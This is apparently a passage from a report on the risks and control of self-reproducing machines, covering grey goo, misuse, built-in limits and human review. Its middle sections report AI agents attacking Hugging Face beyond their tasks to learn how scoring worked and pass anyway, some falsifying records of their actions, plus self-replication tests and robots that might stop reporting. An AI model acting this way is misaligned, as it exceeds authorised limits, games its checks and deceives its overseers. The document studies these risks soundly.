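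The premises are also connected, which makes the overall risk hard to estimate. If each had a one in ten chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be one in 10,000. But a machine that can make all its own parts can also leave its workshop more easily and is harder to stop. If the first premise guaranteed the other three, the chance would be one in ten.

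### Getting supplies without people

Living things prove that making one's own parts from raw materials is physically possible. Grass makes its stems and seeds from air, water, soil and sunlight. No machine comes close, because people still make the difficult parts, and Lipson thinks this dependence protects against runaway growth.

Supporters of the premise reply that this protection may not last. In 2021, Eiben and colleagues thought that the first robots able to reproduce and evolve at least partly by themselves would probably arrive within a decade, which leaves five more years. But such robots could still depend on suppliers, because one assembled from a stock of finished motors and computers could fulfill the forecast.

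A system might also buy parts it cannot make. The premise that it needs no human suppliers would then be false as worded, but suppliers who did not know what they were supplying would not limit the system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models on some of the relevant skills. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2025 were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages of copying themselves, though only in simplified test environments. Buying parts would make a system independent only temporarily, since suppliers could stop selling once they found out. The premise is false of every existing machine, which is the main reason why an uncontrolled physical population is not a near-term danger.

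### Leaving the places that people control

These machines would be most useful in places that are hard to supervise, such as other planets and the sea floor. People would therefore deliberately send them out of reach, so no robot would have to escape to get there.

The Cambridge team behind the mother robot took the opposite view in 2015. Iida pointed out that the robot's children could not become mothers. He also argued that engineers build up a technology piece by piece, learning why each part works, so evolving robots would always remain within people's "expected boundaries and control". He worried that too much fear of robotics would stifle research.

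His answer is convincing for his own robots but much weaker as a promise about all future ones. Iida saw no reason why later children could not become mothers, and said the technology would need careful monitoring. He also praised the experiment for producing designs and movements that engineers would be unlikely to think of. Engineers who understand every motor can therefore still fail to foresee the machines that an evolutionary process will produce.

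Keeping reproduction inside one workshop would help, but Eiben and colleagues describe two ways robots might get around this restriction. They could find another way to reproduce outside, which the group considers very unlikely, or they could stop sending data about what they were doing, which it considers more realistic. A robot could stop sending data simply because its transmitter broke. If transmitting used energy that a robot could otherwise use to reproduce, selection would also favour robots that didn't transmit.

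A robot population on Mars would also have few people nearby to harm. The premise matters most for remote places on Earth, such as a forest or the sea floor, where robots could use the same resources as people without anyone watching them closely.

### Doing something that nobody intended

This premise has more evidence behind it than any of the others. Evolved designs have exploited badly chosen scores for decades, as Sims found with his toppling creatures, and in 2026 AI agents did something similar outside a simulator.

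METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test, and a mistake had made some of its problems impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could pass anyway. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

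These agents were programs running on human-built computers and did not design or make any machines, so the incident is not evidence that a physical system could reproduce. But it shows that a capable agent may understand a limit and ignore it, which no evolved walking robot has done.

Self-reproduction could also change a system's goals. In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, van Hateren (2015) argues that if machines reproduce by themselves and their goals can change, selection will gradually replace any assigned goal with reproduction.

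For example, suppose 1,000 machines spend half their time building roads and half copying themselves, so that each makes one copy a year. A mutation then produces one machine that builds no roads and makes two copies a year. If each copy behaves like the machine that made it, the number of road builders doubles every year and the number of mutants triples.

| Year | Road builders | Machines that only copy themselves | Share that build no roads |
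|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 59,049 | 5% |
| 20 | 1,048,576,000 | 3,486,784,401 | 77% |

The machines could stop building roads without any of them wanting to. Van Hateren expects such a change to be slow in agents as simple as bacteria or insects and much faster in intelligent ones, because intelligent agents must constantly revise their smaller goals. The result could be an occasional "plague" of machines competing with people and other living things. The argument is theoretical, and he accepts that nobody has yet solved the problems of making machines that can gather their own materials and keep evolving indefinitely.

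Farming is a good counterexample, because farmers have bred animals for thousands of years, and most sheep and cows have become more useful to people as farmers chose which ones reproduced. Van Hateren accepts that people could control machines in the same way, but he thinks that intelligent agents would resist it and that forcing them would probably be unethical. Farming also depends on people controlling where the animals live and breed, so the comparison is reassuring only if the premise about machines leaving controlled places is false.

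A second objection is that many robots are too simple to develop new goals. According to Science News Explores, Abdel-Rahman says her block-building robots carry out individual programmed steps and have no artificial intelligence. If such robots also copy their instructions exactly, selection has no variation to act on. But a machine can follow its instructions perfectly and still do harm if the instructions leave something out. In a well-known thought experiment, a very powerful robot whose only instruction is to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclips and the machines that make them.

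Lipson suggests teaching robots human values with many examples of good behaviour, much as people teach children. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins replies that no set of guidelines can cover everything a robot will meet in the real world. Even so, he says he is not worried about self-replicating robots taking over, and he does not expect it to happen any time soon.

### Spreading faster than people can respond

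A short delay can matter a great deal when a population grows exponentially. Suppose a population starts with one machine and triples every year, and people can destroy up to 1,000 machines at the end of each year. There are 243 machines after five years and 729 after six, so if people start destroying them in the sixth year, they can destroy them all.

If people start destroying the machines a year later, the 729 machines grow to 2,187, and 1,187 remain after the first 1,000 are destroyed. A year after that there are 2,561. Any population above 500 keeps growing, because it makes more than 1,000 new machines a year. People could still eliminate the machines by destroying them faster, but they would need more capacity for every year they waited.

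The obvious objection is that people would have years to notice. Large machines that mine rock and build copies of themselves are slow and hard to hide, and published estimates suggest that a fully automated robot economy would double in size about once a year. Freitas calculated that even microscopic robots would be detectable by their waste heat if they multiplied very quickly.

However, machines can be in plain view without anyone realising what they are doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that agents it had launched were carrying out the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. This was so much material that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable. The team also found that in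 about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

People may also notice a problem and hesitate to act. Eiben and colleagues point out that people grow fond of robots with features such as big eyes or pleasant sounds. A person might then give a robot extra energy, let it reproduce or refuse to use the kill switch, and the appealing features would spread through the robot population. Dependence could also make people hesitate, since a base that gets its oxygen from a self-reproducing factory cannot simply turn the factory off.

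The evidence for this premise therefore depends on the kind of system. Software can already act faster than its operators notice. People would probably have much more time to respond to physical machines, but that helps only if somebody is watching and is prepared to stop them.

### Tests of AI programs that copy themselves

Researchers have tested whether AI models can copy themselves to other computers. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the large set of numbers it learned in training. To make a working copy of itself, a model has to transfer its weights to another machine and start a program that uses them.

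*RepliBench*, which AISI introduced in 2025, splits this process into 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, running a copy on another computer and keeping it running. One group of tasks tests whether a copy can make a further copy. The first five leading models AISI tested succeeded at many individual tasks but posed no credible threat of self-replication. AISI simulated some outside services, such as cloud providers and payment companies. It cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to without instructions.

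Other tests have examined longer parts of the process. *SOCK* (2025) mentions earlier studies in which AI systems made separate, running copies of themselves without human help. In its own tests, which also covered whether the copying could continue, the models faced significant obstacles in retaining information and making decisions in groups.

Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports higher success rates with newer models. One model in the Qwen family copied itself to another computer in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, and a smaller one did so in 33 per cent. Agents using Opus 4.6 copied Qwen's weights, rather than their own, in 81 per cent of attempts, and those using GPT-5.4 did so in 33 per cent. The copies could repeat the process on further machines.

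People had already built and connected the computers that received the copies, as with the Morris worm, so success in these tests is not evidence that machines can physically reproduce. A program that spread widely might gain control of existing robots or factories, which could be dangerous, but the number of machines would stay the same until a factory made more using human-made supplies.

### The grey goo debate

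The best-known version of the catastrophe argument combines all four premises in a machine too small to see. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes tiny "assemblers" that could build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. If one assembler and all its copies each made a new copy every 1,000 seconds in a bottle of suitable chemicals, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals didn't run out long before then.

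The danger would come from machines that could copy themselves without specially supplied materials. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He called this "grey goo" to emphasize that machines could outcompete life without being admirable in any way. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, considers "global ecophagy", meaning eating the environment, a more accurate name.

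Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wider audience in 2000 with his *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology posed a new kind of danger because their products could copy themselves, so one machine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that small groups could misuse these technologies, since they would need knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities, and he proposed that people give up the most dangerous research. Freitas made his calculations about grey goo in response to Joy's article.

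In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler gave a different answer in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, arguing that useful molecular manufacturing does not need machines that can survive and copy themselves in the open. A desktop factory, with specialised tools fixed in place and connected by conveyor belts, would be simpler and more efficient. It could make the parts for another factory, but it could not move around or use plants as raw material. They also argued that nobody would build a runaway replicator by accident, because it would be difficult to engineer and have no commercial purpose.

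Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", but accepted that the laws of physics do not rule it out. He thought the chief danger was how people would choose to use a powerful technology when companies and countries were competing. In a later preface to his 1986 book, he blamed public fear on a misreading of it. That is only partly fair, because he did warn in the book that dangerous replicators could be impossible to stop if people made no preparations. The engineering proposal had also changed, from free assemblers to fixed factories.

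Phoenix and Drexler's argument also applies to large machines on Earth. A factory that buys its steel and chips is cheaper than one that must make everything itself, so manufacturers have little reason to build a robot that can make all its own parts from local raw materials. The argument is weaker in space, where launch costs make imported parts expensive, although even there a designer can leave a useful factory dependent on imported chips. The argument also assumes that designers want something useful, so it doesn't apply to someone who wants a weapon.

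### Deliberate misuse

If people intend the harm, the argument does not depend on the premise that the machines behave in unintended ways, since they would be working correctly. Their owners could also supply the parts that are hard to make, choose where to build the machines and hide them, so the machines would not have to do this alone.

Factories that can copy themselves would change how quickly a country or group could arm. Suppose a factory can spend each year making either one batch of weapons or one copy of itself. A factory that makes only weapons produces six batches in six years. If the factory and its copies instead spend the first five years reproducing, there will be 32 factories, which can make 32 batches in the sixth year. An inspector who visited at the end of the fifth year would find 32 factories but no weapons.

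This sort of expansion would be hard to conceal today. The factories would need steel, electricity, explosives and chips, and suppliers and satellites would probably reveal the activity. A rival could also expand its own production. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers a technology that would weaken these protections. People who could build products atom by atom could probably make new weapons quickly and cheaply with a very small manufacturing base. GiveWell was highly uncertain whether grey goo is possible at all, and thought that someone would have to design it deliberately. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose factory that works atom by atom, so this risk is also distant.

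Biological weapons are a much closer example of self-reproduction as a weapon. Bodmer (2022), in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, recalls that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg considered them far more dangerous than chemical weapons. Unlike a chemical, a virus multiplies after its release. It gets everything it needs from the people it infects, whereas a metal robot would need a source of metal ore.

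### Which dangers need several capabilities

Bodmer argues that computers cannot threaten humanity's existence unless they can copy themselves completely without human help and keep getting better at it. He allows one exception, a computer that accidentally starts a nuclear explosion, and also names autonomous armed drones as a danger that needs no self-replication. A system does not have to build copies of itself to cause a catastrophe if people have already built enough dangerous equipment for it to use.

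| Danger | Capabilities it needs | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts outside its authorised scope | None of the physical ones | Happened in July 2026 |
| A design meets its test but harms people | Automated design alone, if people build it without noticing the fault | Possible now |
| Mass production of weapons | Automated fabrication alone | Partly possible now |
| People gradually hand over their decisions | None in particular; people only need to rely on capable machines | Possible without evolving robots |
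| Weapons production that expands itself | Automated fabrication and self-reproduction, with people supplying some parts | Not without human labour |
| Uncontrolled multiplication | Automated fabrication, self-reproduction and very high closure | No physical example |
| Harmful traits that build up over generations | Self-reproduction, inherited variation and selection | Seen only in software |
| Grey goo | Self-reproduction and complete closure in a microscopic machine that can live in the open | No physical example |

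Machines that copy themselves exactly could still multiply out of control, so preventing evolution would not remove that risk. Harmful traits could also evolve in robots that cannot reproduce by themselves. A central workshop that built each generation could produce a dangerous design if it used a bad test to choose the parents, though people could then stop making it. Machines that both evolved and reproduced by themselves would be worse, because a harmful trait could spread to new machines before anyone understood it.

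Domination fits the four premises least well. Grey and Segerie would class it as a systemic risk, which comes from how society uses a technology and does not require any machine to misbehave. People could willingly hand over their decisions to machines that need human suppliers, stay in their buildings and do exactly what their owners intended. Nobody might ever see a reason to stop the machines.

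## Technical limits on reproduction and change

Engineers can limit a self-reproducing machine by withholding something it needs to copy itself or by removing its ability to change. In 2019 Ellery and Eiben proposed six limits for their lunar machine: production in a central factory, salt that only Earth supplies, metals that only a lunar depot supplies, controllers that cannot learn, a ban on machines transmitting to one another, and error-correcting codes. They compared these limits to the Royal Navy's layers of defence against air attack. Each limit could fail, and most would make the machine less useful.

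### Reproduction only in a central facility

In 2021 Eiben and colleagues recommended that robots reproduce only in a reproduction centre, like the birth clinic in Eiben's EvoSphere concept. People could then count the robots, limit how many the centre makes each day, test each one before it leaves, and shut the centre down in an emergency.

In case robots find a way to reproduce outside, Eiben and colleagues suggest making them depend on an ingredient that people control. For robots that stop reporting what they are doing, the group proposes a compulsory data recorder like the one in an aircraft, though a recorder helps only if somebody can recover it. The group also expects an arms race, in which evolving robots adapt to each measure and people have to keep changing them. Robots could adapt to the safety test at the exit, for example, since Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to pass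 a similar check.

The main drawback of central production is slower growth. A population that starts with one machine and triples every year would reach 1.6 million machines in 13 years. A central factory making 10,000 machines a year, the capacity planned for UBTECH's plant, would need about 160 years to make that many.

### The dispute over centralisation

For this reason, Ellery and Eiben decided that central production was impractical for the Moon. They called it the most aggressive of their proposals and said it would remove most of the appeal of self-reproduction. Yet two years later, Eiben and other colleagues put central production first in their published list of control measures.

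Eiben had earlier favoured even less central control. Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011) defined embodied evolution in *Evolution of Things* as a process in which individuals reproduce and are selected without any central program, so the population can grow or shrink by itself. They admitted that it might be hard to keep such a population from dying out or growing out of control. A reproduction centre makes this easier by adding some central control.

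The 2019 and 2021 recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different machines. Ellery's lunar machine is meant to make exact copies of itself, and its value lies in growing from a small launch into a large industry. The robots in the 2021 paper are meant to vary, which is still possible if a centre builds them, and people can then examine each new kind before release. Central production would therefore remove nearly all the value of the lunar project but mainly slow the evolutionary one.

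Production can also grow exponentially while staying in one place. Freitas and Merkle describe two models that NASA's 1980 study group considered. In one, each machine makes a complete copy of itself. In the other, a factory contains many specialised machines that can together reproduce the whole factory, although none can reproduce alone. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, makes the same point about molecular factories, where a machine removed from the system would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Such a factory could double in size repeatedly on a single fenced site with one power supply. Ellery and Eiben's objection holds only if the central factory has a fixed capacity.

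A growing factory would eventually run short of nearby ore, and its owners could not use it to spread an industry across the asteroids. But a single plant can supply a base that needs 100 tonnes of goods a year. For site preparation, central production has few drawbacks, and the 2021 recommendation is better.

### Withheld materials

Ellery and Eiben's alternative is to let machines reproduce anywhere while centralising the supply of something they need. For example, people on Earth could stop sending salt. Without it, the machines could not make silicone, clear glass or some of their magnets, or renew the molten electrolyte they use to extract metals. People could also close a depot near the lunar south pole that supplies tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from meteorite deposits. The machines would then have no tool steel, no ferrite magnets for motors and no cathodes for vacuum tubes.

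Either kill switch would stop new construction without disabling existing machines, but machines could keep building until their reserves ran out. If people cut off the salt when there were 1,000 machines, each with enough for two more copies, the population could still reach 3,000. If each had enough for eight copies, it could reach 9,000. Smaller reserves would make the switch work faster, but a single missed delivery would then stop construction.

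Machines could also get around the restriction by taking scarce materials from old machines, finding another metal deposit or breaking into the depot. Another country could sell them salt. The two switches are useful together because machines that found a new source of either tungsten or salt would still need the other.

The need to deliver salt would also slow growth long before anyone cut off the supply. If each new machine needed one kilogram, the 13th generation would need more than 1,000 tonnes. Designers could reduce deliveries by making machines that need less salt, but a material needed in tiny amounts is easier to stockpile.

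Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the salt restriction would not work on Mars. It would not work on Earth either, because the sea is full of salt. A restriction on an ingredient that does not exist in nature would depend less on location. The machines could not dig the ingredient up, but they might learn to make it in a sufficiently versatile chemical plant. Chemistry cannot produce an element such as tungsten, so a restriction on an element would fail only if the machines found a source of it.

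### Controllers that cannot learn

Ellery and Eiben would fix the connection strengths, or weights, of each neural circuit before construction, so a machine would respond to the same signals in the same way throughout its life. This would prevent it from learning new behaviour, but not from reproducing.

No two printed circuits are exactly alike, which can change how a robot behaves. Suppose an artificial neuron makes a robot turn away from an obstacle when the sensor voltage multiplied by the weight exceeds 0.95. With a sensor reading of 2 volts and a weight of 0.5, the result is 1.0 and the robot turns. If the printer makes the weight 10 per cent too low, the result is 0.9 and the robot drives into the obstacle.

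A person or machine therefore has to adjust the weights after printing. Ellery and Eiben recognise the dilemma, because equipment that can correct a weight can also change what the machine does. One answer would be to adjust each circuit once and then seal it. But on the Moon, the parent machine would probably make the adjustment, so a faulty parent could give its offspring the wrong behaviour even if the instructions contained no errors.

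A fixed controller also makes a machine less able to cope with worn parts or unexpected ground. That may be acceptable for excavation on a surveyed site, since people can design and test a new controller on Earth. But a fixed controller would largely defeat the purpose of robots meant to adapt to unsurveyed places.

For evolving robots, Eiben and colleagues consider a looser restriction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls value loading. Designers might, for example, build robots that prefer not to reproduce outside the centre. Evolution could remove that preference, so the centre would have to check that every new robot still had it. Nobody yet has a reliable way to keep a robot's values fixed while its body and controller keep changing.

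Ellery and Eiben's restriction on radio links has a similar purpose. Machines that can receive messages but not send them to one another cannot pool their computing power, but they also cannot warn one another of hazards or divide up work. People would still need reports from each machine to monitor it, so a design would have to allow transmissions to people while blocking those to other machines. Ellery and Eiben did not work out how to do this.

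### Instructions broadcast from outside

Von Neumann's machine carries a complete description of itself. Freitas and Merkle explain how a machine could reproduce without one. It would in effect be a remote-controlled arm, following instructions sent one at a time by a computer elsewhere. An early proposal by Merkle, which Freitas and Merkle quote, gives the example "move your arm one nanometer to the left". A long series of such commands guides the arm through building a second arm, which then responds to the same signal. When there are enough arms, the operator changes the signal and they build useful products instead.

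The machines stop reproducing when the signal from the central computer stops. They also have no stored description that could mutate. Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. The analogy covers only how instructions travel, since a cell carries its own nucleus, whereas people would keep control of the central computer.

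One advantage of broadcasting for Ellery's lunar machine is that it would remove the need for a bulky memory in every machine. Sending the 300-gigabit description in NASA's plan once over a year would require only about 9,500 bits per second, slower than an old dial-up modem. NASA's 1980 study group considered letting workers on Earth run the factory through a computer on the Moon.

The harder problem is that one set of commands works for many machines only if they are all in the same situation. That might be true of microscopic arms in a tank of uniform chemicals, but it is not true of excavators, because one may meet a boulder where another meets loose dust. Each excavator would need to send back information and receive its own commands, which would take operators' time for machines on the Moon and involve long delays for machines on Mars. A local computer could handle the details, but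 the more it handled, the less the machines would depend on the broadcast.

A broadcast system also has a single point of failure, because a wrong command could reach every machine at once, whereas a copying error starts in one machine and passes only to its descendants. Someone could send a false signal, so the instructions need encryption. A machine with spare memory might also record the commands and replay them later, so designers would have to leave out spare memory as well as the description.

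### A counter that limits generations

These outside controls would be of little use on a probe near another star. In 2022 Ellery proposed a limit built into each machine, modelled on the ageing of cells. Human chromosomes end in repeated stretches of DNA called telomeres, which shorten when a cell divides. After roughly 50 divisions, most cells can no longer divide.

In Ellery's design, the machine stores its description in magnetic-core memory, and a tail of blank memory cells leads into it. The number of cells in the tail is the number of generations still allowed. Reproduction has four stages:

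1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. An offspring counter controls how many copies the parent makes in that generation, normally two.
3. The parent assembles a blank memory for each copy, with a tail as short as its own has become.
4. The parent copies the description into the new memory.

When a cell divides, it becomes two cells, both with shorter telomeres. A parent machine survives copying, so it must shorten its own tail, or it could make new copies forever. The table shows what happens with a tail of three cells and one copy per generation.

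| Generation | Machines | Cells left in each tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |

In this version, the parent removes a cell for every copy, so it does not have to keep track of anything else. Reproduction ends at eight machines because no cells are left to remove.

Making two copies per generation complicates the mechanism. Both copies should have tails of the same length, so the parent must remove a cell before it builds one copy but not before it builds the other. The offspring counter, which could be a simple switch, records which copy comes next. If the switch sticks in the "do not remove a cell" position, the parent can make copies without limit.

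The tail would still limit the number of generations, but not the number of machines in each. If the first machine in a line had a 13-cell tail and this fault, each extra copy would have 12 cells left and could found a family of 531,441 machines. Ellery compares this failure to cancer. Most tumours reactivate an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, so their cells can keep dividing.

The offspring counter may not be worth the risk, because it saves time only if a machine can build two copies at once. If machines build copies one after the other, a one-copy population grows faster.

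Ellery's last defence is a computer virus stored in each machine's memory. If a machine begins a third copy in one generation, the virus rewrites the stored neural network weights so that any controller built from them is useless. He first considered setting all the weights to zero, which would cut the connections between artificial neurons, but thin metal whiskers sometimes grow across gaps in circuits and might restore those connections. He therefore prefers weights that make the network output only its own weights.

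The virus needs its own way of counting copies, because a stuck offspring counter might never register the third copy. The virus could also activate by mistake and ruin a healthy machine's offspring. Removing physical cells from the tail is more robust than changing a number in software, but the parent makes each offspring's tail from new material, and a manufacturing fault could make it too long.

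A working counter will also make the industry slowly disappear, because once the tails are empty, no machine can build a replacement for one that wears out. People could avoid this by keeping a few machines with longer tails in reserve, but they would have to guard those machines.

### Which limits work where

Ellery notes that the supply restrictions would not apply to an interstellar probe, while error-correcting codes would. The other limits also depend on location to varying degrees.

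| Limit | Earth | Moon | Mars | Another star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central facility | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a command to stop may take 22 minutes to arrive | Not under control from Earth |
| Salt from Earth | No | Yes | No | No |
| Metals from a lunar depot | No | Yes, if the machines find no other source | Not designed for Mars | No |
| Artificial ingredient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a fixed stock on board |
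| Broadcast instructions | Yes | Yes | Only for work that needs no quick correction | No |
| Fixed controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generation counter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Limits that work everywhere are built into the machine, so people cannot adjust them remotely if they prove faulty.

### The Foresight Institute's guidelines

The Foresight Institute's guidelines for molecular machines, which grew out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, combine several of these limits. Freitas and Merkle, who helped to write the guidelines, list the main development principles. Artificial replicators must not be able to reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment, their instructions should be error-free, and their designs should limit their spread and make them traceable. The guidelines also discourage evolution within a self-reproducing manufacturing system.

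The design rules recommend artificial ingredients, broadcast instructions and encryption. They also recommend arranging control signals so that no part of a machine works by itself, recording every act of reproduction, and giving each device a termination date. Records could help people find the descendants of a faulty machine, although they do not prevent reproduction or change.

The effect of a termination date depends on how designers set it. If every machine inherits the same calendar date, the whole population stops on that day, whether or not people still need it. If each machine instead stops two years after it is built, the limit barely slows growth. A population in which each machine makes two copies a year would still grow about 2.7-fold each year, compared with threefold if no machine ever stopped.

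The rule about natural environments could be a disadvantage in space. Ellery's machine is meant to use lunar rock as its raw material, and complete closure would let it reproduce on the Moon without any help. To satisfy the rule, designers would have to keep it dependent on something from Earth, such as salt, even if they found a way to do without it.

Freitas and Merkle argue that dozens of built-in safeguards could make malfunctions as unlikely as designers wish. This is plausible for accidents with unrelated causes. But Ellery's counter, virus and error-correcting codes all depend on the same memory, so one serious fault could damage all three. A person or program able to rewrite the design could also remove all three at once. Jacobstein accepts that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. Drafts of the guidelines therefore also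 call for ways to detect and disable dangerous machines. These methods would themselves have to be secure against misuse.

There was little industry for the guidelines to cover. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, endorsed them in 2000, and the physicist Freeman Dyson thought they might be slightly too cautious. By 2006 the draft had become a set of scorecards on which organisations could rate their own compliance. It also incorporated Phoenix and Drexler's argument that molecular manufacturing needs no autonomous replicators.

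### Whether partial control is worse than none

When Ellery and Eiben claimed that partial control is worse than none, they were warning about steering evolution through the score that selects parents. Ellery had already helped evolve a rover's wheels and chassis this way, using a calculation of how hard the rover could pull as the score.

The claim could be true if an illusion of control changes what people do. Suppose a safety check catches 90 per cent of dangerous machines. If people release the same number of machines as before, the check reduces the danger tenfold. But if they trust it so much that they release 20 times as many, twice as many dangerous machines will get out. In general, a check makes matters worse if the factor by which releases increase, multiplied by the share of dangerous machines the check misses, is more than one.

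The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, and it would count against most of Ellery and Eiben's own proposals. They accept that error-correcting codes may only slow evolution, and they recommend several layers because any one of them might fail. The 2021 paper is more favourable to imperfect controls, and suggests using simulations to predict how a robot population will evolve. Present methods cannot make exact predictions, but inexact ones can still be useful, as weather forecasts are.

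The warning is most persuasive when nobody can tell how much control a measure provides. A limit of ten new robots a day has a known effect on numbers as long as robots can reproduce only at the centre. The effect of a score intended to make robots helpful is unknown, because robots may evolve to earn it without being helpful, much as Krcah's falling creatures did. Engineers can test both kinds of control on a few machines that cannot leave the laboratory, but a small test may miss a fault that appears once in a million copies.

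## Human review, responsibility and law

Technical limits restrict what a machine can do, but people still have to decide which machines to build and which to release. Human review can cope with a few new designs or with many identical machines, but not with a population that both grows and varies. The law makes companies and governments responsible for many machines, but legislators wrote most of it with human designers in mind.

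### What a person can check, and when

| Point of review | What a person can check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether the score or written requirement covers everything people want | Loopholes that appear only when a search exploits them |
| Design file | Parts, dimensions, software and changes from the parent | Construction faults, simulator errors and anything the machine learns later |
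| Built machine | Workmanship, strength and behaviour in a test | Rare situations, wear and the combined effect of many machines |
| Release | How many machines go out, where they go and whether people could get them back | What the machines' descendants will be like |
| Later behaviour | What the machine does in real use | Harm that happens before anyone looks, and machines that stop reporting |

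Early checks carry little risk because nothing has been built yet. Later checks rest on better evidence, but by then a machine exists that could do harm. Krcah found the fault in his score for simulated jumping creatures only by watching them fall over. If he had been building real machines, reviewers who checked only the goal would have approved them.

Eiben and colleagues propose inspecting genotypes before construction, but how much a reviewer could learn this way depends on the system. A mother robot genotype had only a few genes, so a person could read it. In the ARE project, a reviewer would also need to see the repaired version of the body. If the robot then learned to control that body during infancy, the reviewer could not tell from the genotype or the repaired design how it would behave. Inspecting genotypes is therefore most useful for enforcing simple rules, such as a maximum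 weight or a ban on cutting tools.

Eiben and colleagues also point out that people can record every robot's genotype and the whole family tree. If one robot proved dangerous, its owners could find and recall its parents, siblings and offspring.

Designs from language models can come with more written material for a person to review. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence stored with Auto-Robotist's design rules as an audit trail. But when the system moved to a larger grid, it kept the rules and dropped the raw results, so a reviewer of the later designs would have to check the earlier library to see whether a rule was well founded.

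All these checks require a pause in which someone can refuse to let the process continue. In 2012 Eiben and colleagues imagined a form of production without such a pause, in which design and manufacture merge into a continuous activity. Anyone who wanted review in such a system would have to add a pause.

### Why growth and variation together defeat review

Suppose reviewing one design takes two hours. If a population starts with one machine and triples every generation, the thirteenth generation adds 1,062,882 machines. The table compares that generation with the 500 robots that the mother robot built, counting each of the 500 as a different design.

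| | 500 machines | 1,062,882 machines |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| All different | 1,000 hours | 2,125,764 hours |

A person who works 1,700 hours a year could review 500 different designs in about seven months. The 2.1 million hours would take 1,250 people a year, and the next generation would need three times as many people.

If machines only make copies of themselves, one design review covers every copy, and software can compare each copy with the approved design to check for construction faults. If a workshop builds varied machines that don't reproduce, review is manageable because the owners choose how many new designs it produces. But when machines reproduce by themselves and every offspring differs, the number of new designs grows exponentially while the number of reviewers does not.

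The example assumes that every difference matters. Rare copying errors would create far less work, which is another argument for copying instructions accurately.

A reviewer who had to approve 1,000 designs in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each, so hiring a few reviewers and telling them to hurry would not solve the problem. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that adding a person does not guarantee effective supervision of a system that works far faster and on a far larger scale than people can.

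### Sampling and automated screening

Inspectors could check a random sample instead. If they examined 3,000 of the new machines and found none dangerous, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 was dangerous. This would take 6,000 hours, a year's work for three or four people. But up to about 1,060 machines could still be dangerous. The maker of an ordinary product might accept that risk and repair faults as customers reported them. However, a dangerous self-reproducing machine that the inspectors missed could pass its fault to its descendants.

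Reviewers would do better to examine every machine while there are few of them, reject the bad designs, and let the remaining machines make only exact copies. After six generations there are 729 machines, which one person could review in 1,458 hours. The population could still grow under this restriction, but it would no longer adapt to new conditions.

If variation has to continue, software can screen every design and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software catches 99 per cent of the dangerous machines and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. In the thirteenth generation, it would flag about 11,670 machines. Fourteen people could review those in a year, whereas reviewing every machine would take 1,250 people. About 11 dangerous machines would go undetected.

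Those figures are invented, and real screening could do much worse. A program checks only what somebody thought to include. Auto-Robotist's automatic checks, for example, confirm that a body uses permitted cell types, is in one piece and has at least one actuator. These checks show that the simulator can run the design, but not that the robot would be safe. Like Ofria's self-copying programs, the 11 machines would also pass on whatever trait had let them through the test by mistake.

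Checking a random sample of the machines that passed would help people estimate how many faulty ones the program misses, but only if it misses many. A sample of 3,000 would have about a 3 per cent chance of including any of the 11 faulty machines. Screening is worthwhile because it saves so much labour, but it cannot justify releasing machines that would be disastrous if even one were faulty.

### Tracking and tracing

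The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep control but did not settle what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for such control, both of which a system must meet.

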